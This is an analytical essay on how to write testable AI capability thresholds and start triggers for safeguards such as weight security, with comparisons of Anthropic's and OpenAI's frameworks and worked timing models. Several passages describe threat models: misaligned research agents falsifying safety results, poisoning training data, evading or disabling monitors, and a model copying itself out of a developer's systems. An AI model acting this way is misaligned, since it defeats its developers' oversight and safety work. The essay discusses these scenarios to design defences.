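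The kind of evidence a threshold uses also matters. Some researchers define advanced AI by its effect on economic growth. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo criticises this practice. He imagines a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking, which is too expensive to change the economy much but might still convince a government that the restrictions on it are sufficient. He also points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and he accepts that growth could come first. But a regulator who waited for AI to show up in growth figures would take a large and unnecessary risk.

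### Four measures and their windows

| Measure | Window opens | Window closes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Already open, since better protection is useful at any level | When a thief can reach a model that is dangerous, or that the thief could make dangerous |
| Oversight of automated AI research | When agents carry out research tasks long enough to test the methods on | When agents do most of the research and could deceive or disable the oversight |
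| Verification hardware in chips | When engineers can build it and governments know what they want to check | When the chips already sold without it are enough to train a dangerous model |
| International agreement | When governments take the danger seriously enough to negotiate | When one side is sure of winning, or so many others have the technology that a deal cannot bind them |

For oversight, both ends of the window depend on what agents can do, and they may be close together. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that human control stops being feasible once systems are capable enough. If developers are going to hand decisions to AIs, it recommends using systems only slightly more capable than those needed to automate safety work. Above that level, an oversight method that worked a year earlier may still be running but no longer offer much protection.

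Verification hardware would let an outsider check how the owner of AI chips is using them, for example whether they are running a larger training job than a treaty allows. Suppose factories begin fitting it to every new chip, while the world's stock of computing power doubles each year and no old chips are retired. After three years, chips without the hardware make up only an eighth of the stock, but they still provide as much computing power as the whole world had when the factories switched, and better algorithms keep making them more useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, if training a dangerous model required nine times as much computation as the old chips could supply when the factories switched, those chips could train one two years later.

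This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that somebody could gather all the old chips and that algorithms keep improving at the same pace. Still, the window closes once manufacturers have sold enough unmonitored chips, possibly years before anybody trains the dangerous model on them. A test showing that the model is dangerous would therefore come after the window had closed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some international agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. For example, the United States and China could each promise that, if it built superintelligence first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country values a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources more than a 20% chance of all of it, so both have a reason to sign. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has that reason.

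A small model shows what happens in between. Suppose a country values a share $s$ of the future at $\sqrt{s}$, so that the first part of the share matters most, and has a probability $p$ of winning everything in a race. It prefers the guaranteed share if

$$\sqrt{s} > p, \quad \text{or} \quad s > p^2$$

With an even chance of winning, a country would accept any share above 25%. With a 70% chance it would want 49%, and with a 90% chance it would want 81%. The leader therefore stops accepting an equal split once its chance of winning passes about 71%. Some split would still be better for both countries than racing until the leader is certain to win, but the terms get steadily worse for the country behind as the leader's chance rises.

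The square root is only an illustration, and the model assumes that each country can trust the other to keep the bargain afterwards, which may be the hardest part. Even so, it shows that this window closes because of the size of one country's lead, which testing a single AI system, however well, would not reveal.

### A map from research automation to measures

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out which measures should be ready at which stage of automated AI research. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors work at institutions in both China and North America. That is encouraging, because rivals in both places would have to accept the measures.

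Clymer and colleagues' first threshold comes when AI agents automate most of a laboratory's internal research and engineering. A laboratory has reached it if losing its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, they want the laboratory's staff to understand in detail how it trains its models, tests them and makes sure they are safe, even though agents do much of that work. They also want tools that detect agents seriously misusing computing power.

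Both measures respond to what a misaligned agent could do from the inside. It might falsify the results of a safety experiment, plant harmful material in training data, or use computation meant for experiments to look for ways around the systems that monitor it. The oversight therefore has to work even against agents trying to defeat it, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

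The other threshold is the point at which agents can rapidly improve AI to catastrophic capabilities with few resources. Clymer and colleagues define each part of that:

- *rapidly* means, for example, within a year;
- *catastrophic* means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people;
- *few resources* means less than 100 times the training computation of frontier developers, and no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

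They think AI may never reach this stage. If it does, developers should by then be telling their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk, including risks from models they use only internally. Their security should also be able to stop a very well-resourced attacker from stealing a model, and stop the model from copying itself out of the developer's systems.

This map is more lenient than the regulator's demand for weight security "before a model can do most of a laboratory's research", because it ties the strongest security to the higher threshold. The stricter wording is worth keeping. Clymer and colleagues point out that a thief could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without a talented human workforce. A model that does most of a laboratory's research would replace much of that workforce.

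Anthropic may already be near the lower threshold. Lifland and colleagues read METR's findings to mean that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. On that reading, giving up AI would cut the pace by about 41% ($1 - 1/1.7$). If staff were the only limit on progress, laying off half of them would cut the pace by 50%, so Anthropic would be just short of the threshold. If computing power is a large part of the limit, the layoffs would slow progress less, and Anthropic could be past the threshold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times is too wide to show which is true. If AI accounted for the whole speed-up, giving it up would cut the pace by anywhere from about 23% to 67%.

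AI capabilities may also be arriving sooner than the map assumed. Clymer and colleagues extrapolated that agents might do software tasks that take a person a full working week by early 2027, and GPT-6 Astra may have done so by September 2026. They also wrote that most safety practices need over two years of preparation, so a developer that began on the day the paper came out would still not have finished. They call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and recommend strengthening controls step by step as automation advances. To follow that progress, a developer would track how much code its agents write on their own, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful its staff find them.

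### The cost of acting too early

If missing the window were the only danger, work on every measure should begin immediately. But starting early can also do harm, and how much depends on the measure. Securing model weights too early wastes money and gets in researchers' way, but the security stays in place. The harm from pausing AI development too early is harder to judge, because an early pause may use up political support that a later one would need.

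Karnofsky, who has disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, its president, wrote in 2023 that the world would pause AI development immediately if everyone shared his views. He now thinks a global pause that year would have been worse than one at roughly the capability level where the original responsible scaling policies implied stopping. He thinks a 2023 pause would have cut off opportunities to do meaningful alignment research and to learn about AI more generally, while barely reducing catastrophic risk.

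A commenter on *The checklist*, an essay about what AI developers need to do to succeed at safety, would also concentrate on the late stages, putting much more effort into buying time once AI systems can replace human researchers, or nearly can. A large supply of AI labour could then help, for example by producing demonstrations that convince others of the risks. The commenter would aim for more than three years before competition forced anyone to build substantially superhuman systems.

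The advocate of slowing down who debated Karnofsky thought a short pause in 2023 would have been valuable mainly because it would have made later pauses much more likely, and did not claim that it would have achieved much on its own. The advocate also favours measures that slow development gradually, such as taxes on AI chips, liability for harm and limits on building data centres, partly because each would make it easier for governments to do more later.

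The two sides disagree about how an early pause affects the chance of a later one. If the early pause does harm $c$ and the later one has benefit $V$, the early pause is worthwhile when it raises the chance of the later one by more than $c/V$. If $V$ is ten times $c$, the increase must exceed ten percentage points. But an early pause could also lower that chance, if people conclude that the alarm was false or if laboratories race harder after it ends. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* raises the opposite worry, that society might never lift the ban. Nobody has tried a global pause on AI, so there is little evidence about whether an early pause would make a later one more or less likely, or by how much.

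Governments can build much of the capacity to pause AI development without pausing it. A register of large data centres and the legal power to halt a training run would make a later pause easier, and neither would have stopped alignment research in 2023. These measures are good candidates for an early start, while the halt can wait until AI reaches a capability level at which a halt would prevent more harm.

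### Where capability stages mislead

An AI system can be strong in some skills and weak in others. Kokotajlo suggests that the skills for winning a political struggle or a war might be easier to develop than those for speeding up the whole economy, just as AI has surprised people before by mastering supposedly hard skills first. A regulator who watches only research ability could miss a model that is mediocre at research but excellent at manipulating people. One remedy is to give each safety measure several thresholds, one for each danger, and require the measure when the first threshold is reached. This takes more tests and still leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of.

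If the important skills are closely linked, one scale would be enough, but AI might quickly go from being able to do nothing important to being able to do everything. Kokotajlo presents the two possibilities, that the skills are closely linked or that they aren't, as a dilemma, and a regulator probably can't know in advance which is true.

Even gradual progress can cause this problem if it is fast enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and significantly superhuman systems follow within a year. The forecast is now old, but it shows how rapid progress can make a start trigger too late. If a measure takes three years and must work by the time AI can do every job, a trigger at 20% leaves no spare time,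 and if progress is twice as fast, the measure is 18 months late. When the intermediate stages might be that short, the safe trigger is a level AI has already reached, which means starting now.

Another difficulty is that how people use AI models may matter more than how capable the best model is. An agent can sabotage a laboratory's research only if the laboratory gives it access, and a weaker agent with broad access may be more dangerous than a stronger one without it. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the American and British government institutes tested models only before external release and had no way to track what developers used internally. A threshold for oversight should therefore cover agents' access as well as their ability.

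For defences outside the laboratory, such as patching software before criminals can attack it, diffusion matters more. The time that counts runs from the developer's warning to the government until malicious people get the same capability. Diffusion can also delay the help that AI offers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that procurement rules and worries about data privacy could keep political decision-makers from using advanced AI at key moments, even though it already exists.

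Some windows do follow the calendar. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that technology can speed up while people and institutions do not. If a century of technological change happened in a decade, the people in charge would have a tenth of the usual time to respond to each development, as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Even in an emergency, institutions keep to their schedules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA had to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance, and its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

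Diplomatic openings can be rarer still. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, when the main treaty will be 60 years old. Rules left out of those agreements might not get another chance for a long time. Political support is also hard to predict, even for people who plan around it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recent proposal by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes a way to delay superintelligence. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

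Choosing who holds office may be the clearest case of a window that closes by the calendar. MacAskill and Moorhouse want responsible people in charge when superintelligence arrives, and terms of office usually last for years. The next American presidential term begins in January 2029. If AI takes over most of a laboratory's research in 2027 or 2028, the president who has to respond will be the one voters chose in November 2024, when no AI system could reliably finish a task that takes a person a day.

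## Writing a capability threshold that can be tested

"Before a model can do most of a laboratory's research" describes a stage of AI capability, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether a given model had reached it. To make the threshold testable, a writer has to name a harm, work out what an AI system would need to be able to do to make that harm likely, choose an observable sign of that ability, and specify the safety measure it requires.

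For weight security, the harm might be that a state steals a model and uses it to overtake everyone else in AI, taking fewer precautions than the developer did. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, notes that the top research teams probably have no more than a few hundred people each. A model that could do these researchers' jobs might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of them. The dangerous ability is therefore doing such a team's work at a similar cost. Success at tasks taken from researchers' daily work, or a jump in the pace of progress, could be a sign that a model has this ability. The required safety measure is security that can hold off a strong espionage programme.

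Karnofsky calls the capability in an if-then commitment a tripwire, and he has five criteria for a good one:

- An AI system with the capability would plausibly endanger society if its developer released it widely without special safeguards.
- Bringing the danger down to a low level could take difficult measures.
- Without those measures, the damage could be very high. Karnofsky looked for a real chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
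- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a test.
- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

Requiring the measures to be difficult rules out many thresholds that people might otherwise write. If a measure is quick and cheap, a developer can adopt it as soon as the danger looks at all plausible, so a calendar deadline is enough. The damage also has to remain high after society reacts. If criminals start using AI for fraud, for example, banks can spend more on detecting it, perhaps using the same AI, before the losses become very large.

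OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a similar list to decide which dangers to track, but adds two conditions. The harm must be impossible to cause with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or irreversible. The second condition is closely tied to timing, because a late measure can still help with a harm that can be undone.

Comparing models with the tools available in a fixed year also prevents a threshold from drifting. Suppose the threshold instead covers any model that improves an attacker's chances by 50% compared with the tools already available. Five successive models could each improve those chances by 15%, which would double them overall, without any one model reaching the threshold.

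### Starting from the hardest test

In 2024 the companies' thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation. Karnofsky cites Google's, which covered AI "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats, and OpenAI's, which referred to "meaningfully improved assistance". The companies tested models on much easier tasks, such as answering questions about dangerous materials. That was reasonable while models did badly, since a model that fails an easy test is far from the threshold on almost any reading. Once models pass, the result is neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger, and whether a model has reached the threshold depends on how words like "significantly" are interpreted.

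Karnofsky proposes describing a *limit eval* for each threshold, the hardest test of the capability that people could in principle run within a year or so. For persuasion, he would ask professional campaigners to use AI to beat the known cost of changing a vote. They would test their method on volunteers, with some randomly assigned to traditional persuasion for comparison. In an old precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory had new physics PhDs try to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

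A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, because a controlled test is easier than the real world. But nobody would have a practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as if there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability. Designers of cheaper tests can also use the limit eval, by picking a task that a model would need to be able to do to pass it. A model that fails the task is probably below the threshold.

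For research automation, a limit eval might give a model several of a research team's real projects and the team's computing budget, then compare its results with the team's after a few months. That would be expensive and slow. Karnofsky acknowledges that many research tasks are hard to judge without letting them run for months. Such a delay is a serious drawback when models improve as quickly as they did in 2026.

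### Compute, perplexity, capability and risk

A threshold doesn't have to refer to a dangerous ability directly. The alternatives are easier to measure, available earlier or closer to what people care about, but each can fail in its own way.

| Basis of the threshold | What it tracks | When the figure is available | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of the training run | Before training | Better methods make smaller runs more dangerous |
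| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text | During training | It misses some gains, and laboratories' figures are hard to compare |
| Precursor ability | A skill that the dangerous ability seems to need | Before the dangerous ability, if the link holds | The model gets there by another route |
| Tested capability | The dangerous ability, or something close to it | After testers have worked with the model | The test is too easy, or testers don't get the best out of the model |
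| Estimated risk | The probability and severity of harm | After analysts have modelled attackers and defences | Nobody can estimate it reliably |

A developer knows how much computation it will use before it starts a training run, and outsiders can check the figure fairly easily, which is partly why lawmakers have based thresholds on computation. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. A threshold set between the two would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one. As algorithms improve, models below a fixed threshold also become more capable. At the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a model trained just below the threshold two years after a legislature adopts it would perform like one that needed nine times as much computation at the time of adoption.

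*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, then using the results of capability tests to decide whether the developer needs stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published around the end of November 2026, proposes using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for thresholds that all laboratories share. The company calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text, so a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely options.

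According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that laboratories split text into pieces of different sizes. If a word averages 1.3 pieces, a perplexity of 8 per piece is about 15 per word. Pachocki also accepts that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which have mattered a great deal in recent models. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures to help establish a common measure, but they come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

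A more basic problem with a perplexity threshold is that it isn't tied to a harm. No known perplexity corresponds to being able to replace a research team, so any figure would be a guess about where the danger starts. OpenAI partly makes up for this by requiring developers to show that people can still monitor the model before they go beyond the first threshold, because monitoring has become harder as models have become more capable. The perplexity figure would then only determine when a developer has to produce that evidence, which is a sensible use for a rough measure, much like using compute as a filter.

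Estimated risk is at the other extreme because it refers to the harm itself. Regulators in other industries already set risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

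An AI threshold of this kind might limit how much a model adds to the risk of a major cyberattack. As an invented example, suppose that 20 groups a year try to cause a blackout costing more than $10 billion, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that society will tolerate an increase of one percentage point in the yearly risk. The risk starts at 0.2% and may rise to 1.2%, so each group's chance may rise to 6 in 10,000. The capability threshold is then the ability to make such a group six times as likely to succeed. But if AI makes the attack look so easy that 200 groups try it, the risk reaches 2% even if each group's chance of success stays at 1 in 10,000.

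Nobody knows how many groups would try, which is why Koessler and colleagues don't want risk estimates to settle decisions on their own. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds. This seems right for now. Writing down an acceptable level of risk beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a valuable model, that the risk was acceptable all along. But it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge.

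Precursor abilities are most useful for early warning, and so for start triggers. Karnofsky suggests that AI which beats professional campaigners could be a sign that more extreme manipulation is coming. But dangerous abilities may not develop in the way people expect. He notes that AI models might speed up research by complementing human researchers' abilities instead of copying them. A laboratory that waited for its models to master each part of a researcher's job could then miss the acceleration.

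### What experts want from a threshold

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts in September and October 2024 how strongly they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. They invited 379 people, mostly from an OECD network of AI policy experts, along with AI researchers from outside it, and 166 took part. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

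Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56), followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They disagreed most strongly that AI companies should set thresholds alone (−1.43). They didn't want governments to set them alone either (−0.42), and preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and the people affected. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid even outside the companies. Karnofsky's financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI are an example.

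Respondents were lukewarm about having compute thresholds at all (0.28) and disagreed with each other about them more than about anything else in the survey, even though they wanted thresholds that outsiders can check and compute seems the easiest to check. They were much more favourable to capability thresholds (1.13) and risk thresholds (1.07), while agreeing that the limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21) and that reliable ways of estimating risk are lacking (1.23). Using compute to choose which models to examine, and capability to decide what to do about them, partly resolves this conflict between what respondents preferred and what outsiders can check. On average, respondents moderately supported the first use (0.68) and strongly supported the second (1.21).

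Respondents from the private sector slightly disagreed that compute thresholds should be used to select systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents agreed (0.79). They were also less keen on having companies notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so these differences are based on few people, but they are in the direction you would expect if conflicts of interest affected the answers.

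The survey is less useful for deciding which measure a threshold should trigger. Respondents agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13). They supported pausing development if a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company can't provide adequate safeguards (0.83), though less strongly than they supported adding safeguards (1.23). Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. The averages are therefore more useful for choosing between thresholds than for deciding whether to have any.

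### How two companies define automated research

Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Each company's top threshold is reached if a model can replace researchers or if progress speeds up by a stated amount. Anthropic's thresholds are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dates from July. OpenAI's date from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework that contains them. Karnofsky's proposal has the same structure and is included for comparison.

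| Threshold | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | "double the rate of progress" | The rate it would expect, and its fastest extended progress, without much help from AI |
| OpenAI, High | A "mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | None | Its researchers in 2024 |
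| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new generation of models in "1/5th" of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Karnofsky | AI does all the work of a top company's main research teams, at similar cost | "dramatic acceleration" | Progress in 2022–2024 |

The gap between a doubling and a fivefold speed-up is larger than it looks. Suppose a research project consists of five weeks of people's work and five weeks of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the researchers twice as productive, the project takes seven and a half weeks, so progress is only a third faster. Even if AI did their work instantly, the project would still take five weeks, which just meets Anthropic's threshold. To meet OpenAI's, it would have to take two weeks, so AI would also need to cut the waiting, perhaps by designing experiments that need less computation. On these assumptions,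 a laboratory could automate all of its researchers' work and still fall far short of OpenAI's acceleration figure, so OpenAI would have to rely on its alternative test, a superhuman research agent, to detect the change.

Anthropic had to clarify this point in its own policy. An earlier version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers noticed could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant the pace of progress. In the example the policy now includes, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean a gain of nine times nine, or 81, in one year. A laboratory that read "doubling" as nine times two would declare the threshold reached much too early.

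The lower thresholds also differ. OpenAI's High threshold for research automation works as a start trigger, because the company wants to have made significant progress by then on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. Anthropic previously had a threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". The current policy contains no entry-level threshold for AI research, although Anthropic says that adding earlier or more measurable thresholds may be sensible. Adding them would be sensible, because a security team cannot tell from the definition of the top threshold alone when to begin.

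The two companies also attach different measures to their thresholds. OpenAI requires strong security controls at High, and at Critical it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At its own threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems search for signs of trouble, and a published risk report that an outside expert reviews. It includes security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. A regulator who borrowed Anthropic's definition of the capability would still have to write the security requirement.

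### Three indicators of automated research at Anthropic

Suppose the regulator now asks whether AI already does most of the research at Anthropic. The company reported three relevant figures in 2026, and they support different answers.

| Indicator | What Anthropic reported | Does AI do most of the research? |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May | Yes |
| Leadership | Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development work in August | No, but the share had been under 1% in February |
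| Pace | No sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI | No |

The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, and the leadership figure from a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. A regulator who had defined "most of the research" as most of the code would have required full weight security by May 2026 at the latest. If the regulator had used leadership instead, it could have found the same company barely halfway to the threshold three months later.

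The code indicator goes off early because writing code is only part of the job. If a researcher spends 30% of the week writing code and Claude does 80% of that, the researcher saves at most 24% of the week and gets about a third more done. The saving is smaller if someone has to check the code. The indicator is also easy to manipulate, since a laboratory could lower the AI's share by having employees rewrite its code. Schuett and colleagues' respondents agreed that thresholds are vulnerable to this kind of manipulation (1.20), usually known as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

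Leadership is closer to what the regulator means, because it covers who directs the work as well as who types it. But someone has to decide what counts as leading, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An outside examiner would want to rate a sample of the same work independently, preferably without knowing which parts Claude had led.

The pace of progress is the quantity most closely tied to the harm, but it is also the hardest to measure, as METR's November review showed. Anthropic's wording requires the total pace to double and AI to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the increase. METR's central estimate is that the pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, which would put the company right at the threshold. If AI's contribution had to double the pace by itself, the company would fall short, because Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the pace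 by 1.7.

The period of comparison could change the answer again. Anthropic compares the pace with its fastest progress over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. If progress then was 20% faster than in the period METR used, METR's factor of 2 becomes about 1.7, and the pace is still some way below the threshold. METR's full range, from 1.3 to 3 times, is consistent with either answer on any of these readings.

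An indicator based on pace also tends to confirm a crossing late. OpenAI's version requires a fivefold speed-up for several months. If that means three months, the laboratory will have made as much progress as it would have in 15 months at the 2024 rate before it can confirm crossing the threshold, and a thief could have taken any of the models it built in that time. Anthropic reduces this problem by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one, but whether the threshold applies can then depend on a forecast, which is open to disagreement.

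### A rewritten threshold for weight security

The regulator can use these indicators together. A more testable version of the requirement might read:

> A laboratory must be able to stop a well-resourced state from stealing its models' weights before either (a) its models can complete, without help, tasks that account for half the working time in a sample of the laboratory's research tasks from 2024, or (b) the laboratory's pace of progress reaches one and a half times its average between March 2024 and October 2025. An accredited outside examiner chooses the sample and judges both conditions. Both conditions also cover models that the laboratory uses only internally.

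Weighting tasks by working time keeps hundreds of trivial jobs from deciding the result. The sample comes from a fixed year because agents take over the easy work first. If the examiner used each year's remaining human tasks, the list would keep getting harder and the models might never reach half, even in a laboratory with hardly any researchers left. However, solutions to old tasks may have ended up in the models' training data, so the examiner would have to keep some tasks secret and replace those that leak.

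Condition (b) is set at one and a half times the old pace, not double, to leave some time for measuring it. Unlike Anthropic's threshold, it applies whatever the cause of the speedup, because a laboratory's models become worth stealing just as soon whether it doubles its pace by buying more chips or by automating research. Anthropic has a reason to consider the cause, since progress from automating research is more likely to keep accelerating.

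The two conditions would have given different results in October 2026. OpenAI's agents, working alone, still failed at more than half of the company's research tasks that take a person two to eight hours, so the company had not met (a) on those tasks. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic had probably met (b) and would already have needed security good enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

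## Counting back from the threshold to the start of the work

If Anthropic did meet condition (b) in October 2026, it should have started building the required security long before. The rewritten requirement still lacks a start trigger, so the company could not have used it to work out when to begin.

### The start trigger

Four quantities determine the trigger:

- $H^*$ is the capability threshold, expressed as a time horizon.
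- $D$ is the doubling time.
- $L$ is the measure's lead time.
- $R$ is the delay between a model reaching the trigger and the laboratory deciding to build. It covers testing the model and arguing about the results.

Once a model reaches the trigger, the laboratory needs $R$ months to decide and $L$ months to build. In that time the horizon doubles $(L+R)/D$ times, so the trigger has to lie that many doublings below the threshold:

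$$H_{\text{start}} = H^* \cdot 2^{-(L+R)/D}$$

Suppose the threshold is 160 hours, about a working month, and the measure takes 4 months of testing and deciding, then 12 months to build. These figures are illustrative, as are those in the comparison of rules below. The three doubling times are roughly the ones METR found for models since 2024, 2023 and 2019.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | Start trigger |
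|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.3 | about 4 hours |
| 4 months | 4 | 10 hours |
| 7 months | 2.3 | about 33 hours |

The trigger in the top row is about an eighth of the one in the bottom row, although the measure and the threshold are the same. A regulator who writes a start trigger therefore has to forecast the doubling time. The lead time matters just as much. With a doubling time of four months, increasing the lead time from 12 months to 20 lowers the trigger from 10 hours to 2.5.

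### Four rules compared

Imagine a regulator whose best available model has a horizon of 2.5 hours today, which is month 0. The threshold of 160 hours is six doublings away. The regulator expects a doubling every four months, so expects models to reach the threshold in month 24, and could write any of these rules:

- The measure must be ready by month 24.
- The laboratory must act once a model reaches the 10-hour start trigger.
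- The laboratory must act once a model reaches the threshold itself.
- The laboratory must start building in month 12, or earlier if the 10-hour trigger leads it to.

The table shows when the measure is ready compared with when models reach the threshold, assuming that a laboratory with a deadline finishes the measure on the deadline day.

| Doubling time | Threshold reached | Ready by month 24 | Act at 10 hours | Act at 160 hours | Trigger or month 12 |
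|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Month 18 | 6 months late | 4 months late | 16 months late | 4 months late |
| 4 months | Month 24 | On time | On time | 16 months late | On time |
| 7 months | Month 42 | 18 months early | 12 months early | 16 months late | 18 months early |

In the top row, a model reaches 10 hours in month 6, so the laboratory finishes 16 months later, in month 22. That is four months late, because models reached the threshold in month 18. Under the third rule, the laboratory starts only at the threshold and always finishes 16 months late, unless it stops development while it builds. An if-then commitment without a start trigger is the third rule plus a promise to stop, and it is safe only if the company would really accept a 16-month halt.

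The start trigger does better than the date in both rows where the forecast was wrong, but not by much. When the doubling time is three months instead of four, the regulator's forecast is off by one month for every doubling. The date depends on all six doublings and is six months late. The trigger has four doublings after it and is four months late. If $n$ is the number of doublings that a rule still has to forecast, its error in months is

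$$n\,(D-4)$$

with a negative result meaning late. A start trigger removes the forecast error only for the doublings that come before it.

This makes triggers least useful for the slowest measures. If the measure took 20 months to build, the trigger would be at 2.5 hours, where the best model already is. The laboratory would have to start immediately, and the measure would be exactly as early or late as one set by date. A trigger also doesn't help if the pace changes after it is reached. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months until it reaches 10 hours and every two months after that, which is less far-fetched since METR's review of Anthropic. The threshold then arrives in month 16, and both the dated measure and the triggered one are eight months late.

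A regulator who cares more about lateness than about cost can set the trigger for the fastest plausible progress. With a trigger at about 4 hours, the measure is ready on time if the doubling time is three months, about five months early if it is four, and about 21 months early if it is seven. With the equally cautious deadline of month 18, the measure would be on time, six months early and 24 months early in the same three cases. The trigger still wastes less, though the difference is again small. Neither rule corrects for a builder who underestimates the job. If construction overruns by half a year, the measure is ready half a year later under both rules, whatever the doubling time.

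The fourth rule is for triggers that nobody notices. Testers might use tasks that are too hard, fail to get the best out of a model, or spend months disputing the result. If the laboratory then does nothing until a model reaches the threshold, it is 16 months late. Under the fourth rule, it starts building in month 12 anyway, because a date requires no testing, and is at most six months late even with a doubling time of three months. Month 12 is a *long-stop date*, when a conditional requirement applies even if its condition hasn't been met. The drawback is that when progress is slow, as in the bottom row, the measure is ready 18 months before anyone needs it instead of 12. This seems a minor drawback for weight security, which is useful at any level of capability.

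### How long real measures take

Twelve months is an optimistic lead time for the security the regulator wants. The American research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels for protecting model weights, based on the attackers each level could probably stop. Security Level 3 (SL3) is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and SL4 is meant to stop most ordinary operations by leading intelligence services. SL5 should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A model that could do most of a laboratory's research would surely be a top-priority target, so the regulator's wording implies SL5.

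RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community and include work that could take years. RAND called for eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3, and for weights to be stored on a network with no outside connection except when serving users. The 32 experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. If the second group is right, no lead time is long enough, and the only protection is not to build the model.

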